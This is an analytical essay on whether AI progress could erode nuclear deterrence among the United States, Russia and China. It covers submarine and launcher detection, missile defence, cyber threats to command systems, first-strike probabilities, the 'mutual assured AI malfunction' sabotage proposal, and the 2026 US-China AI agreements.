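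In his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

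Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their argument on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. If that advantage isn't enough to coerce North Korea, AI-driven economic growth alone probably wouldn't let one great power coerce another.

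Nuclear weapons protect a country's most important interests better than its lesser ones. A government might credibly threaten nuclear war to save itself, but not to win a dispute over a remote island. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a country subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Fearon also thinks the first country to use advanced AI well in battle might seize marginal territory. Nuclear weapons could therefore prevent a decisive strategic advantage without preventing a lasting lead.

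### The three arsenals

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles. According to The News, the yearbook puts the American and Russian stockpiles at about 3,700 to 4,400 warheads each, with more than 1,700 deployed on each side. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) reports that the yearbook's figure for China is 620.

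China's arsenal is the smallest of the three, so an attacker would probably have the best chance of destroying it. But a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of it would still leave 62 warheads.

The United States, Russia and China each spread their nuclear weapons across several kinds of launchers. The United States uses submarines, bombers and underground silos. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which the United States has avoided because the public would object to nuclear weapons on the roads. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles in flight, or block the order to fire.

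### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine could fail. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean covers well over a hundred million square miles and seawater blocks radar. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, but temperature, currents and the shape of the seabed distort sound, and ships add noise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide.

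AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sensors. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a wake on the surface that satellite radar may detect. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, including some in waters the rival controls. The rival could jam them, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

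The Cold War gives some reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet nuclear weapon at once.

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is less confident that submarines will stay hidden. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a possible system in which a dense network of satellites would search the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones would follow each submarine the satellites found. The lasers would need clear weather, and the drones would need much better autonomy than they have now. As an unusual countermeasure, Fearon mentions that Russia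 could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could keep them in Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

Mobile launchers are an easier problem for AI. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them. In most published models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where each one is because it bombards the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. AI that narrowed that area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

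The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, hiding launchers in tunnels or driving them faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Even with Maven, American forces could not stop Iran, a far weaker opponent than Russia or China, from firing missiles in the 2026 war.

### Missile defence

A defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect incoming missiles, predict their paths and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. It also has to tell warheads from decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an attack on the scale Russia could launch.

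AI could help missile defences recognise decoys and could help design lighter interceptors. But the software would have to learn from data about enemy missiles, and a rival could mislead it by behaving differently in tests than in war. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and a desperate government might smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country in advance.

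Pimpale argues that AI could make defence affordable. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the defender loses a spending race. If AI cut each interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would win.

That would require a hundredfold fall in the cost of interceptors, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in military hardware costs by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor and the missile cost the same, and decoys would still favour the attacker. Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from production and parts, though Pimpale argues that much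 of their cost is also office work.

### Disrupting the order to retaliate

An attacker might try to stop orders from reaching its rival's nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American system for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so knowing their location would be of little use.

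Cyber attacks are the hardest threat to judge, because outsiders know little about these networks or their weaknesses. The December 2026 announcement about cryptography suggests that AI can find flaws that human experts have missed, but nobody has said publicly whether those flaws affect nuclear systems. Fearon recommends separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks. Governments can also use several independent systems, so that one intrusion doesn't disable them all.

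Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might delay retaliation long enough to help the rest of a first strike succeed. But the attacker couldn't test it on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war.

An attacker that cut off a rival's leaders from their nuclear forces could still face retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a retaliatory strike, and the commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

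### Why a leader could not be sure of success

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 200 launchers and that an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

and on average two survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per launcher.

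Missile defence would improve these odds. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the defence stopped 90 per cent of them, the chance that nothing got through would rise to

(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)²⁰⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

Moderate improvements in several areas could therefore add up to a serious threat. But the attacker would still face an 18 per cent chance that at least one nuclear missile would get through.

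Real failures would be correlated, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software against many launchers. In an extreme case, the software has a 99 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 1 per cent chance of missing them all because of a new type of decoy. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and two still survive on average. The chance of a perfect strike is now 99 per cent instead of 13 per cent, but if the strike fails, all 200 launchers survive.

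The decision would then depend on whether the chance of being fooled was 1 per cent or, say, 20. An attacker could hardly find this out beforehand. Even if trials were independent, it would need about 6,000 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below 0.05 per cent. It could practise tracking launchers, but not spotting decoys that the rival had kept secret. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI enough to attack, even if told that it had found all of China's nuclear weapons.

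Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs a perfect strike. Most academic experts think even a few surviving warheads would deter an attack. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. If AI reduced the expected damage that much, a threat to escalate might become more believable, even if no sensible leader would carry it out. How much damage a country would accept is a political question, however accurate its targeting software becomes.

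Sudden AI progress could also create a dangerous period. Rivals would have years of warning about new satellites and interceptors, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in AI that analyses existing intelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that very fast AI progress could change their conclusions. Even without a first strike, rivals that feared one might let junior officers launch weapons or keep more missiles ready to fire at short notice. That would protect their ability to retaliate, but it would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

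### How belief in a decisive lead could cause a war

The war that Katzke and Futerman fear could begin with a limited attack. A government that expected the leading country's superintelligence to neutralise its own nuclear deterrent might use cyber attacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping the leading country wouldn't start a nuclear war in response.

Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know how close the project was to succeeding, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so the leader would have little reason to race either. Such a large project would be hard to hide. And if the rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

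Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China got its bomb. That restraint offers some reassurance, but the temptation to attack a superintelligence project could be much stronger, because such a project might let one country dominate the world, which China's bomb did not threaten to do.

China may also prefer to copy American AI. Karl Mueller suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that Chinese leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what they need and put it to better use. That is plausible while China is only months behind and expects to stay close, but would become less so if copying stopped working.

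Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a small game. Each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should do the same if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The result depends heavily on the invented scores. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent, and a country that distrusted its rival would race.

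### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a government that saw a rival approaching a monopoly on superintelligence would disable the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres.

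"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rival states can already deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. It recommends that governments make this standoff safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

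Russia would matter more under MAIM than its AI industry suggests. A country doesn't need good AI models to damage someone else's data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that any rival would resort to sabotage if it felt threatened. The United States, China and Russia could therefore each have close to a veto over the others' most ambitious AI projects.

The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project is becoming dangerous. They can see a huge data centre from space, but not what its computers are doing. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less. A rival might therefore strike too late, or attack a project that posed no danger.

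Covert sabotage is also hard to trace. Training runs often fail without interference, so a company may not know whether an attack or a software fault was responsible. This makes sabotage tempting because the victim can't easily retaliate, but it also weakens deterrence. A government that blames the failure on bad luck will try again. If it does suspect sabotage, it might blame the wrong country.

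Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a leader built its data centres underground to protect them, construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. They add that hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage. Rivals could also threaten other targets during the long construction.

Their reply is weaker against dispersal. About 29,000 H200 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, about 4 per cent of what a big AI data centre needs. A government could hide several such runs among ordinary commercial work and store copies of the results elsewhere. But a project that depended on running millions of AI researchers would be easier to find, because it would need far more chips.

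Escalation is the most dangerous problem. Missiles aimed at an American data centre would be an attack on the United States, and its government might fear that they carried nuclear warheads or that more would follow. A threat that could lead to nuclear war is credible only when the alternative seems nearly as bad. Such a threat might deter an open attempt to build a world-dominating AI, but a government would hardly risk nuclear war over a modest improvement in a rival's models. The leading country could therefore advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

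For the same reason, MAIM would not make countries equal. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, its lead shrinks to three months, but it returns to seven if the leader delays its rival by the same amount. Ordinary military AI would keep improving, so one side could still gain an advantage in drones or targeting.

MAIM is therefore more likely to delay a decisive lead than to prevent one permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and they hope governments will use the time to agree on inspections. Without such an agreement, the leader's AI might eventually get better at defending its networks than rivals are at attacking them. Pimpale also warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, since a rival can't undo training the leader has finished. Nuclear retaliation would still threaten the leader's cities after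 that point.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

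The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

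The wording is loose enough that an officer who spends 70 seconds approving a target Maven suggested is "involved", and each side can decide for itself which actions are "major". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly criticizes promises to keep a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions, because governments have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

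The announced terms do not limit computing power, missile interceptors or the development of superintelligence. They also provide for no inspections, and neither side promised to leave the other's data centres or nuclear command networks alone. According to Pimpale, such limits are hard to negotiate because a leading country has little reason to sign a treaty that mainly helps a country that is behind.

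The incident channel could still help if a data centre failed during a crisis and one government suspected the other of sabotage. Russia is outside the arrangement, although it has far more nuclear warheads than China and has probably gone furthest in letting drones choose their own targets.
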